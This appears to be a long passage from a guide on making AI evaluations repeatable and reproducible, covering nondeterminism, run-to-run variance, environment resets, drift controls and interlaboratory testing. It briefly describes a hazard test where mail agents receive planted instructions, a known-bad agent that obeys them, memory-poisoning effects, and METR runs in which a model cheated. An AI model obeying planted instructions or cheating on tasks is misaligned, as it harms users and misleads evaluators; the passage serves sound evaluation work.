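| Numerical precision | Coarser rounding can change a close choice between two words | Not disclosed |
| Sampling settings | More randomness gives more varied replies | Temperature 0; the service accepts no seed |
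| Reasoning effort | More reasoning may help the system solve a task or notice a planted instruction | Medium |
| Prompt template | Some systems react to small changes in wording | System prompt, file hash 5d2e… |
| Harness commit | New code can alter what the system sees | 7c1e0b4 |
| Container image | A newer software package may behave differently | mail-test, hash 91af… |
| Tools | A missing or faulty tool makes some actions impossible | Read mail, send mail, calendar; no text from attachments |
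| Network access | The system may find answers online | Model service only; a test request to another site failed |
| Time and token limits | A tight limit cuts off long attempts | 10 minutes and 60,000 tokens per task |
| Grader version and prompt | A new rule or grading model can reverse verdicts | Log search 1.3 for violations; model judge for summaries, prompt hash c08b… |
| Retry rules | Repeating only the failed runs raises the score | One retry after a server error, none after anything else |
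| Starting data and date | Leftover data can help or mislead the system | Mailbox hash 3fa6…; clock set to 1 September 2026 |

Some of these items look minor but can have large effects, as the amount of reasoning did in the FAR.AI experiment on model graders.

The harness should fill in as much of the record as it can during each run, because people tend to write down the settings they meant to use rather than the ones they used. An entry such as "not disclosed" is still useful, because the undisclosed setting might explain why a later score differs.

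### Why outputs differ at temperature zero

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a score, and the software that runs the model chooses a token. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always takes the highest-scoring token, so the same prompt should always produce the same reply. In practice the reply often varies, and *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) explains why.

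The cause starts with rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and the same thing happens when it adds the other 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

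The order of addition depends on how busy the server is. To save time, a server processes requests from many users together in a batch. With a large batch, each core of the graphics processor can compute whole sums alone. With a small batch, some cores would otherwise be idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and combine the parts at the end. The same request can therefore get slightly different token scores at quiet and busy times.

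Usually the same token still has the highest score. But if two tokens have almost equal scores, the rounding can reverse their order. The model then calculates its next scores from text that includes the changed token, so the rest of the reply may differ too.

A model on a shared service can give different replies to the same prompt because other users' traffic unpredictably changes the batch in which the prompt is processed. Thinking Machines Lab rejects the common explanation that replies vary because the cores of a graphics processor finish in an unpredictable order. The calculations that produce a reply normally don't depend on which core finishes first, and the lab got the same result every time when it repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor. Testers with their own server should therefore get the same replies if they send identical batches to the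 same hardware and software. Users of a shared service can't ensure this at any temperature setting, because they don't control the batches.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a model's replies can change with the batch size and the number and version of GPUs. The effect is especially strong in reasoning models, where a small early rounding difference can lead to a different line of reasoning and sometimes a different answer.

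### Making outputs repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the three operations in which a model adds long lists of numbers, so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch size. To test this, it sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero. With the ordinary software, the model gave 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With the rewritten operations, all 1,000 replies were identical throughout.

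The 80 replies came from one prompt and one model, so they don't indicate how much variation to expect elsewhere. But they show how a harmless difference could affect a score. Both birthplaces are correct, but a grader that searched for "Queens" might reject the eight replies that began with the city.

Repeatable output takes longer to produce. On a smaller model, generating 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 55 seconds with the first repeatable version. An improved version took 42 seconds, still 61.5% longer than the ordinary software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% with the same approach built into SGLang, a program for running language models. SGLang also lets users set a seed for each request. The seed is a number that makes random choices repeatable, so replies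 can be identical even at temperatures above zero.

The feature doesn't work in every set-up. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* lists only three supported programs for attention, the calculation that relates each token to the earlier ones. vLLM, another program for running models, has basic support, and its *Batch Invariant Feature and Performance Optimization* tracks the work that remained.

Researchers have since looked for faster ways to produce repeatable output. *LLM-42* (2026) measured 24% to 36% lower output per second in SGLang's repeatable mode, which would make a fixed job take 32% to 56% longer. Its method generates tokens at nearly full speed, checks them with a fixed-size calculation, and rolls back any that differ. It runs this check only on requests that need repeatable output. *MarginGate* (2026) checks only the tokens that seem at risk of changing. It sets its risk threshold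 on one set of mathematics problems, then tests it on three other datasets.

*CoRun* (2026) instead uses padding to keep the size of the work constant. In the paper's own comparison, LLM-42 did well when few requests needed repeatable output but slowed down when most did, because it had to run checks more often. An evaluation usually needs every request treated the same way, so padding may suit it better.

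Repeatable output makes faults easier to find. If the testers change one line of the harness and a reply changes, they know the new code caused it. But repeatability doesn't make a score more accurate. If the mail agent ignores a planted instruction and the software produces 20 identical repeats of that run, the testers still have only one independent run for calculating an upper limit. Different hardware might have changed the result of a close choice. To estimate how often an agent misbehaves, the testers need varied runs under the settings its users will have.

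### Three aims of repeating a test

Someone reproducing a score may be trying to check the calculation, see how much the system varies, or find out whether the conclusion holds more widely. Each aim requires keeping different things fixed.

| Aim | What stays the same | What is new | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute the score | Saved outputs and verdicts | Only the calculation | A mistake in the calculation, or a missing file |
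| Rerun the system | System, items and test condition | The outputs | Chance, or an unnoticed change in the condition |
| Repeat the finding | The claim | The items, the grader or both | The first result depended on those items or that grader |

Recomputing a result from saved verdicts takes little work and remains possible after a provider withdraws the model. It can't show that the verdicts were right, because it reuses them unchanged, including any errors.

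*VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) describes three ways to check its study of altered images meant to make a model output a chosen phrase. Readers can replay the saved verdicts of the model that judged the replies, which reproduces the published figures exactly. They can ask the same judge again, though disagreement is expected in up to about 5% of cases because the judge's provider offers no seed. They can also use another judge with the same instructions. All three methods reuse the saved replies, so none reruns the tested models.

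A 5% disagreement rate can matter a lot when the event is rare. The judge found some trace of the chosen phrase in only 50 of 6,615 cases, while disagreement on 5% of the cases would be about 330. If a small share of those disagreements concerned that verdict, the count of 50 could change substantially. For rare events, evaluators should report agreement on the flagged cases separately.

### Variation between runs and between items

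Suppose an invented ability test has 200 items. The system solves half of them with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.5, so its expected score is 70%. One attempt at an item with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for the easier items and 0.25 for the harder ones. If the attempts are independent, the variance of the score on these 200 items is:

(100 × 0.09 + 100 × 0.25) / 200² = 0.00085

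The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, about 2.9 percentage points. The difference between two reruns has a standard deviation of 4.1 points, so a fall in score from 72% to 68% is little evidence that anything has changed.

If the testers draw 200 new items each time, from a large pool that is half easy and half hard, they will sometimes get more hard ones. Each new item then has a 0.7 chance of success overall, and the variance of the score is:

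0.7 × 0.3 / 200 = 0.00105

That gives a standard deviation of 3.2 points. The extra variance of 0.0002 comes from the choice of items. It would disappear if the testers always drew exactly 100 of each kind.

Running each item several times and averaging the results reduces the variation between runs, but doesn't affect the variation between items.

| Runs per item | Standard deviation on the same items | Standard deviation with new items |
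|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 points | 3.2 points |
| 5 | 1.3 points | 1.9 points |
| 20 | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.4 points |

However many runs they do, testers who want to generalise beyond these 200 items can't get below 1.4 points without adding items.

Another system might always solve 140 of the items and never solve the other 60. Its score would stay the same when the items were rerun, but would vary by the same 3.2 points with new items. After one run per item, nobody could tell the two systems apart, because each would have about 140 successes and 60 failures. The testers need at least two runs per item to separate variation between runs from variation between items.

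Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call the two quantities benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3). Benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on all the similar questions the benchmark could have included. They compared ways of estimating both on 22 leading models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (mostly reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages).

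Evaluators often calculate a margin of error by dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. In the invented example, that gives about 3.2 points, which is right for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. The choice between the two kinds of accuracy can affect a ranking. NIST's *New Report*, which announces the publication, notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

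Keller and colleagues also recommend generalized linear mixed models, a method common in other fields. In a simple version, the chance p that a system answers a question correctly depends on its ability and on the question's difficulty:

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

The method treats the difficulties as random draws from a wider set and estimates them together with the abilities. When its assumptions hold, it gives smaller margins of error for generalized accuracy than simple averages do.

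It also separates variation between questions from variation between runs. On two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about tables and one about logical fallacies, a set of models averaged about 83%. The models answered individual table questions more consistently across runs than individual fallacy questions, but the table questions differed more from each other. An evaluator would therefore gain more from extra questions on the table task and from extra runs on the fallacy task.

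The difficulty estimates can reveal poor questions. On GPQA-Diamond, they had little connection with the question writers' difficulty labels. NIST suggests that people and models may find different questions hard, or that the labels may be wrong.

Generalized accuracy depends on what counts as a similar question. If a benchmark's makers chose its questions because they were unusually hard, a statistical model can't turn the results into an estimate of accuracy on ordinary ones. The grader and the software can also affect which system scores higher. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends splitting the variation in scores by source, because an agent that looks better may only be suited to the chosen tasks.

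### How consistent agents are

An agent makes many choices in a row, so a small early difference can change everything it does afterwards. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran agents built on 15 models five times on each task. They used the 165 tasks in GAIA's validation set and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, after excluding 24 airline tasks that earlier researchers had found to contain errors. They set the temperature to zero wherever the provider allowed it.

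One measure of an agent's consistency on a task is (2s − 1)², where s is the share of runs that succeed. It is 1 if every run has the same result and 0 if half succeed. With five runs, a 4–1 split scores 0.36 and a 3–2 split scores 0.04. A null agent that always fails also scores 1, so the measure means little without the agent's accuracy. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would average 0.2 over five runs, because some tasks would split 5–0 or 4–1 by chance.

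All 15 models had low outcome consistency, including the newest. They took similar kinds of action in each run, but often in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can attempt a task in more ways.

Rounding may explain only part of this. Users can't set the temperature of reasoning models, so Rabanser and colleagues left them on their default settings, which may choose tokens partly at random. GAIA's tasks also require web browsing, and web pages can change between runs. The results come from one scaffold for each benchmark, and other scaffolds might give different ones.

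Rabanser and colleagues also changed the test condition. Most agents coped well when tools failed or data arrived in a different format, but many did worse when the researchers paraphrased the instructions. A general description of the prompt is therefore not enough to rerun the test.

Outside readers found a mistake in the consistency calculation in an earlier preprint of the study, so anyone comparing consistency figures should check which version they come from.

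NIST's draft guide on benchmark evaluations treats the number of runs per item as a setting that balances cost against uncertainty. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), submitted by Rabanser's group, argues that repeated runs should be a basic requirement. It says developers can work on a fixed set of failures but can't easily plan for failures that move from task to task. A single run doesn't show which kind of failure an agent has.

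### Resetting the environment

An agent can change its environment during a run. If a mail agent deletes a message in one run, the next run starts without that message. Testers should rebuild the environment before every run and check that the rebuilt copy matches the original.

*STAGE-Claw* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) fixes and records the test condition for 40 tasks involving files, email, calendars, notes and reminders. Before accepting a task, a checking agent builds the task's environment twice from a clean state and compares snapshots of the two. For files, the software sorts the list and hashes every path and its contents. Each test run then starts in a separate operating system with a new agent that has no memory of earlier runs. The runs take place one after another so that two agents can't change the same calendar at the same time.

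Matching snapshots show only that the recorded data match. Liang and colleagues record just the titles of notes, so the snapshots of two builds could match even if the text of a note differed. Their calendar snapshot covers the 30 days from the current date, so one taken two months later will miss the original events even if nobody has changed the calendar. Testers could avoid both problems by recording the full text of each note and using fixed dates for the calendar.

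The checking agent combines its tests into a score out of 100 and accepts tasks that score above 80. People then review the accepted tasks. Making matching builds a separate requirement is safer, because a high score on other tests can't make up for an environment that changes between builds.

A small experiment by Liang and colleagues shows why the agent's memory needs resetting too. They moved some of the instructions for four tasks into the memory of an agent based on Qwen3.5-Plus, then added other entries.

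| What the researchers added to memory | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3 |
| Irrelevant entries | 44.0 |
| Conflicting versions of the facts | 37.3 |
| Plausible but false entries | 33.8 |

The sizes of these drops are uncertain because they come from one model and four tasks. The agent also relied on its memory more than it would in a task with complete instructions. But notes left over from an earlier run could contain any of these kinds of entry.

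In the main test, Liang and colleagues ran each of 11 models once per task and counted the first valid run, meaning one where the environment was correct and the grading finished. Discarding invalid runs is reasonable if the decision doesn't depend on how well the agent did. But if the agent itself can break the environment or the grader, this rule could remove some of its worst runs.

### Using controls to detect drift

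Some changes may be missing from even a careful record, such as an unannounced update to a provider's servers or a mail tool that starts to shorten messages. To detect them, testers can repeat the same controls with every batch of tests. In the invented mail test, they could regrade 100 saved logs and run the known-bad agent on the same 20 messages each time.

| Batch | Saved logs with the original verdict | Known-bad agent obeyed | Agent under test obeyed |
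|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 2 | 100 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 3 | 100 of 100 | 14 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 4 | 88 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The agent under test scored zero every time, so its results don't reveal a problem. In batch 3, the grader still gave the old verdicts on the old logs, which suggests that the change happened earlier in the test. Chance is an unlikely cause, since an agent that obeys 95% of the time would obey 14 or fewer of 20 instructions in only about one in 3,000 batches. The testers should look for the markers in the model's recorded input and rerun the batch after the repair. In batch 4, the grader itself changed, so the testers can regrade the saved logs with the old version without rerunning the agents.

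The known-bad agent may behave differently from one test to the next because its model has changed. The testers can check this by building two known-bad agents, one on the same hosted model as the agent under test and one on a downloaded model that they keep on their own server. If only the hosted agent behaves differently, the provider has probably changed something. If both do, the fault is more likely to be in the mailbox, the tools or the harness.

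An ability test can use a downloaded model with a known score as its reference. With one run per item on the 200 invented items, the scores of two batches would have to differ by about 8 points for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Five runs per item would reduce that to about 3.6 points. If the reference model's output is repeatable, a single changed token is enough to show that its software has changed, but not whether the change affects scores.

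Testers should spread the controls through each batch, because a provider can change the system halfway through. If a control gives the right result on Monday and the wrong one on Friday, every run in between is suspect until the testers find out when the change happened.

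## Getting the same result in another laboratory

Repeating the controls with every batch shows whether one laboratory's test has changed. A second laboratory, with its own servers, software and staff, may still get a different score. Measurement scientists call agreement between runs in one laboratory repeatability, and agreement between laboratories reproducibility.

### Variation within and between laboratories

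Scientists measure repeatability and reproducibility with an interlaboratory comparison. The organisers send samples of the same material to several laboratories, and each laboratory measures them several times by the same written method. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets out the standard procedure in *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2019). The 2025 edition mainly corrects typing errors and updates references.

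The procedure treats each result y as the sum of three parts:

y = m + B + e

Here m is the average over all laboratories, B is one laboratory's average minus m, and e is the random error in a single measurement. The variance of e is the repeatability variance, and the variance of B is the between-laboratory variance. The reproducibility variance is the sum of the two.

Suppose three laboratories each run the same AI model five times on the same test and get average scores of 58, 62 and 66, with a standard deviation of 2 points among the runs within each laboratory.

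- The repeatability variance is 2² = 4.
- The variance of the three averages is (4² + 0² + 4²) / 2 = 16.
- Some of that 16 is chance, because an average of five runs has a variance of 4 / 5 = 0.8. The between-laboratory variance is therefore 16 − 0.8 = 15.2.
- The reproducibility variance is 4 + 15.2 = 19.2, and its square root, the reproducibility standard deviation, is about 4.4 points.

With these figures, two single runs in one laboratory will differ by more than 5.5 points about 5% of the time. For two runs in different laboratories, that threshold is 12.1 points. Almost four-fifths of the variance comes from differences between the laboratories, so extra runs would hardly help, and the laboratories need to find out what they are doing differently.

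Testing in three laboratories can reveal such a problem but can't measure its size precisely. The standard deviation of the three laboratory averages is 4 points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 25 points, assuming the averages are normally distributed.

ISO also requires the same operator to make the repeated runs with the same equipment, within a short time and without recalibrating in between, unless recalibration is part of every measurement. If earlier results might influence later ones, the organisers can label the samples so that the operator can't tell which are repeats. The laboratories measure material at several levels, because the variation may depend on the level. For an AI test, the levels could be a weak, a middling and a strong reference model that every laboratory can download. In a hazard test, models with planted behaviour could serve as the shared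 references.

The method applies only to measurements on a continuous scale whose results are roughly normally distributed. An average over hundreds of tasks usually meets these conditions, but a single pass-or-fail result or a score close to 0% or 100% does not.

Laboratories can agree closely on an incorrect result, for example because they share a faulty grader. A control can expose the fault. ISO distinguishes precision, the agreement between results, from trueness, the closeness of their average to a true or accepted value.

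### The joint testing exercises

Government institutes began comparing their AI tests in 2024 through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The UK government says the network has since become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and that the UK coordinates it.

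*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes the first exercise, which took place in October and November 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer.

| Institute | GSM8K at first | GSM8K after debugging | SQuAD2.0 |
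|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4% | 96.4% | 82.7 |

For GSM8K, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. Singapore and the United States used the same eight examples, but their scores differed by 6.5 points. The institutes shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the differences to the software that extracted the answers and to the limits on reply length. After debugging, the standard deviation of the three scores fell from 3.4 points to 0.9.

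A shared set of saved replies with known grades could have exposed a fault in extracting answers before anyone ran the model. It would not have exposed a limit that was too short, because such a limit cuts off a reply while the model is still writing it. Each institute would have had to run a few reference problems through its whole harness to find that fault.

The remaining gap of 1.6 points between Britain and the United States is probably not all due to chance. The published margins, 0.6 and 0.5 points, match the standard errors for GSM8K's 1,319 questions. Those errors include variation from the choice of questions, but both institutes used the same questions, so the margins overstate the uncertainty about the gap. Britain seems to have used different worked examples, which may explain part of the gap.

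The SQuAD2.0 scores differed because the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts. The US institute had the model reason before answering and spent extra time refining detailed instructions. The British and Singaporean institutes gave basic instructions without asking for reasoning, and Singapore's also included four examples. The institutes suggested reporting scores from several prompting strategies, since a single score would not show the effect of the prompt.

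Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led a second exercise that tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists six other participants: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise, which tested agents and involved the same nine members. One part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Singapore ran the main tests, and the other institutes graded the transcripts in their languages. This arrangement tests whether graders agree, but not whether different laboratories would get the same behaviour from the agents.

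One model grader's verdict differed from the human verdict on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other's differed on 23% to 41%. Human annotators also disagreed with one another, for example about whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor without anonymizing it. Some always chose pass or fail, while others were more willing to mark a run as impossible to assess. Seah and colleagues recommend agreeing on pass and fail criteria for ambiguous tasks before the test.

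In the other part, the UK institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two open models on cybersecurity tasks from Cybench and Intercode. They first ran a common baseline with a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens and the same programming tools. Each institute then varied different settings. The main statistical analysis has terms for the model, task and settings but none for the laboratory, so it can't estimate between-laboratory variance. If an institute's servers affected its scores, some of that effect could be mistaken for the effect of the settings that institute varied.

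Seah and colleagues also found faults in the test environment. Both agents failed one Intercode task in all ten attempts. In the transcript the researchers examined, the agent could not download a file that was available through an ordinary web browser. Another task named the wrong file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Using a keyword search, the researchers found signs of such problems in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. Running a reference solution inside each laboratory's environment would have exposed the blocked download.

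A smaller test by Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) covered data leaks in 12 routine office tasks. The two institutes agreed on the agent's main features beforehand.

### Scores that measure different things

Two accurate scores for the same model on the same benchmark can differ greatly. On one day in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the scores came from different harnesses. The lower score came from the Standard harness, which is the same for every provider and which ARC Prize uses to compare models. The higher score came from a harness with features that OpenAI designed to manage the information the model keeps in view. In effect, the two scores measure different systems. Another laboratory would need to know the harness, as well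 as the model and the benchmark, to know which score to expect.

METR's June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gives an even wider range, from 11.3 hours to over 270. Both figures estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate is 11.3 hours if runs in which the model cheated count as failures, and over 270 if they count as successes. METR doesn't consider these figures robust, and it had already warned in May that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The upper figure is therefore poor evidence that the model can do tasks that would take a skilled person 270 hours.

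More runs would not resolve either difference. Reports of the ARC-AGI-3 scores need to describe the harness, and reports of the METR estimates need to state the rule for handling cheating.

### Identical settings or tuned settings

Two laboratories checking each other's work should use identical settings, because any difference in their scores then points to chance or to a difference in how they ran the test. Comparing two models is harder because the same settings can suit one model better than the other.

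In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) tested older models on a set of school science questions in two common formats. In the first, the software checks which full answer the model assigns the highest probability. In the second, the prompt lists the answers with letters and the model chooses a letter. Switching to the second format lowered Falcon-7B's score from 40.2% to 25.9% and raised Mixtral-8x7B's from 56.7% to 81.3%, widening the gap between them from 16.5 points to 55.4.

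The same setting can affect two models differently. In the joint cybersecurity test, one model's next token was sampled from only the 64 most likely, while the other model had no such limit. Raising the temperature for both therefore added more randomness to the model without the limit. Seah and colleagues suggest that this is why higher temperatures lowered only one model's score.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends in its 2026 guide that evaluators always grade different models' outputs the same way. Whether they also use the same prompts and settings should depend on what they want to learn. A prompt that doesn't suit a model reveals little about what the model can do, so a test of maximum ability may need a different prompt for each model.

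An evaluator who spends a week tuning one model's prompt and an hour tuning another's is partly measuring their own effort. Tuning on the questions used for the final score also inflates that score. As a starting point, the Network suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and keeping 20% to 30% for the final score, plus a few more for early experiments. For a benchmark of 200 questions, that could leave only 50 for the final score. At an accuracy of 70%, the standard error would double from 3.2 percentage points to 6.5. The Network stresses that the number of tuning questions matters more than their share, so a large benchmark can keep a larger share for the final score.

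I think evaluators should publish each model's score under common settings and, if they tune, a second score under tuned settings. They should give every model the same tuning budget, and describe that budget and the prompts they rejected. A second laboratory can rerun the tuned prompts to check the score, then do its own tuning to see whether the conclusion depended on who wrote the prompts.

### Whether the provider serves the named model

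Two laboratories can request the same model by name but get answers from different models. A provider may send some requests to a cheaper model to save money, or serve the right model in a degraded form. The Network's guide lists these causes of degradation: coarser rounding, faults in the software that runs the model, a badly configured chat template (the format in which the software passes messages to the model) and changes to the provider's settings.

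A benchmark score is a poor test for partial substitution. Suppose a provider sends 10% of requests to a model that scores 50% on a test where the named model scores 70%. The expected score falls by only 2 points, which is less than the 2.9-point standard deviation between runs in the earlier 200-item example.

Auditors can compare many replies from the service with replies from a trusted copy of the model. Each model has its own pattern of likely words and phrases, and a statistical test flags the service if its replies differ from the trusted copy's pattern by more than chance would usually produce. A single reply cannot show partial substitution, because the cheaper model could have produced a similar one.

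Honest providers complicate the comparison because they can serve the same model in different ways. For example, some penalize repeated words, which changes the replies but not the model. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that allows for such differences. It scores each reply by how poorly it fits the claimed model and counts the replies that score above a cutoff. The researchers set the count that triggers an alarm by generating replies from a local copy of the model under a range of legitimate settings.

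On 26 honest services, the false alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When another model answered 10% of requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. Auditors need a copy of the model the service claims to run to generate the reference replies, so the test can't be used on most closed models.

The least favourable of these figures are a detection rate of 69% and a false alarm rate of 6.9%. At these rates, an alarm is ten times as likely from a service that substitutes as from an honest one. If one service in 20 substitutes, only about a third of the services that set off an alarm are actually substituting. Ten independent tests of an honest service have about a 50% chance of producing at least one false alarm. An alarm is therefore a reason to repeat the test on new replies before accusing anyone.

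For closed models, auditors can collect reference replies from the developer's official service. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) does this for relays, which are companies that pass users' requests on to model providers. In its main tests, the negative control is a service that runs the claimed model with the same settings as the reference. A false alarm rate from that control doesn't show how often the test would flag an honest relay that uses different settings. The method also can't detect a change the developer makes to the official service before the auditors collect their reference.

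Checking which model an agent runs on requires another approach, because providers often add system prompts, which change the model's wording. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that tests based on wording can therefore wrongly flag honest providers. Its method puts the model in situations where it must choose a tool and compares how often it picks each one. The test distinguished the two model versions in all 630 pairs. This result measures only sensitivity, so auditors also need the test's false alarm rate on services that run the right model.

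### Published or secret test items

Publishing a benchmark's questions and answers lets other laboratories rerun the test and find its faults. Outsiders found many of the errors described earlier by reading the tasks and graders of SWE-bench Verified and τ-bench. But developers may then train on the published answers, deliberately or by collecting web pages that contain them.

Secret items reduce this risk, and governments have started to use them. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a NIST programme, AITE, that tests models on data they have not seen, starting with models that process both images and text. But outsiders can't check secret items for mistakes. If the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, and its developer can't see why.

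A laboratory can publish a random sample of the test items and keep the rest secret, which gives some of the benefits of both approaches. Readers can inspect the sample for faults, and a model that scores much higher on the published items than on the secret ones may have memorised the published ones. This comparison needs many questions, because in the CleanScore simulations audits with only 100 rarely detected even a large advantage.

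The laboratory should also give the secret items to a second trusted laboratory, which can rerun the test and check the answer key. The first laboratory can publish a hash of the secret file at the start and release the items when it retires the test.

### What official texts ask for

NIST's draft guide, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2, January 2026), covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. NIST does not seem to have published a final version, and the Network's guide still cites the draft. NIST's guide is voluntary, so even a final version would not oblige anyone to run controls.

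The Network's guide, which is also advice, recommends keeping full logs of what the model and the grader did, together with the model version, provider, code version and settings. It also recommends labelling each log as debugging, tuning or the final run. The guide endorses preregistration, in which evaluators write and approve their plan, and even a draft of the report, before they start working with the model. It doesn't mention positive or negative controls.

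Developers can sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Network's guide, Appendix 3 of the Code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the result reflects what happened in the test, not a fault in the method. External validity means that the result also holds in real use.

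The Network's summary of the appendix lists these three properties but doesn't specify how to show them. Controls would be good evidence of internal validity, and an interlaboratory comparison would be good evidence of reproducibility. A developer could try to meet the requirement with other evidence, such as expert review, but an assessor judging that evidence can still ask what result the test gave for a known-good case and a known-bad one.

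### What to send with an evaluation

Besides the tasks and the code, a second laboratory needs cases with known results so that it can check its copy of the test before using it on a new system.

| What to send | What the second laboratory does | Where to look if the result is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Saved outputs with correct verdicts | Grades them | The grader, or the software that extracts answers |
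| Reference solutions and a null agent | Runs them through the whole harness | Tools, files, network access or time limits |
| A known-bad agent, for a hazard test | Runs it on the planted cases | Delivery of the planted content, or the grader |
| A downloadable reference model, with hashes of its files | Runs the full test and compares the score with the expected range | Prompts, sampling settings, software or hardware |
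| Full logs from the original runs | Compares them with its own logs | The first step at which they differ |

The laboratory should follow the table in order, because a wrong score from the reference model is hard to interpret if the grader might be faulty. In the invented mail test, the laboratory would first grade the 100 saved logs and then run the known-bad agent, as the original testers did to detect drift.

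The expected range should come from several laboratories, because repeated runs in one laboratory show only how much that laboratory's own scores vary. In the earlier example, one laboratory might publish a range of 60 to 64 from its own five runs, and the other two laboratories' averages would both fall outside it. Calculated from all three laboratories' results, the range for a fourth laboratory's average would be 42 to 82, with 95% confidence. That range is almost useless, because three laboratories are too few to estimate well how much laboratories differ. With ten laboratories and the same spread, the range would narrow to about 52 to 72.

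Laboratories should investigate a score outside the range, but it doesn't prove that the new laboratory is wrong. In the GSM8K exercise, Singapore's score was furthest from the others, and it was the one that changed. If laboratories look for faults only in unusual results and stop when the scores agree, their results will move towards the majority's even when the majority is wrong. They should accept a correction only if the logs show the fault, and they should look for the same fault in the other laboratories' runs.

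Readers can also use logs to check the written report. In Seah and colleagues' detailed results, higher temperatures lowered Model E's score and left Model F's almost unchanged, but their summary of key findings reverses the two models. A reader with the logs could recount the successes to find out which is right.

The package should use separate items for the reference cases and the final score. Publishing the reference answers doesn't affect a downloaded model whose files stay the same, but developers of later systems could train on those answers. If the same items counted towards the final score, the checks on the laboratory would still work, but new systems' scores would become less reliable.
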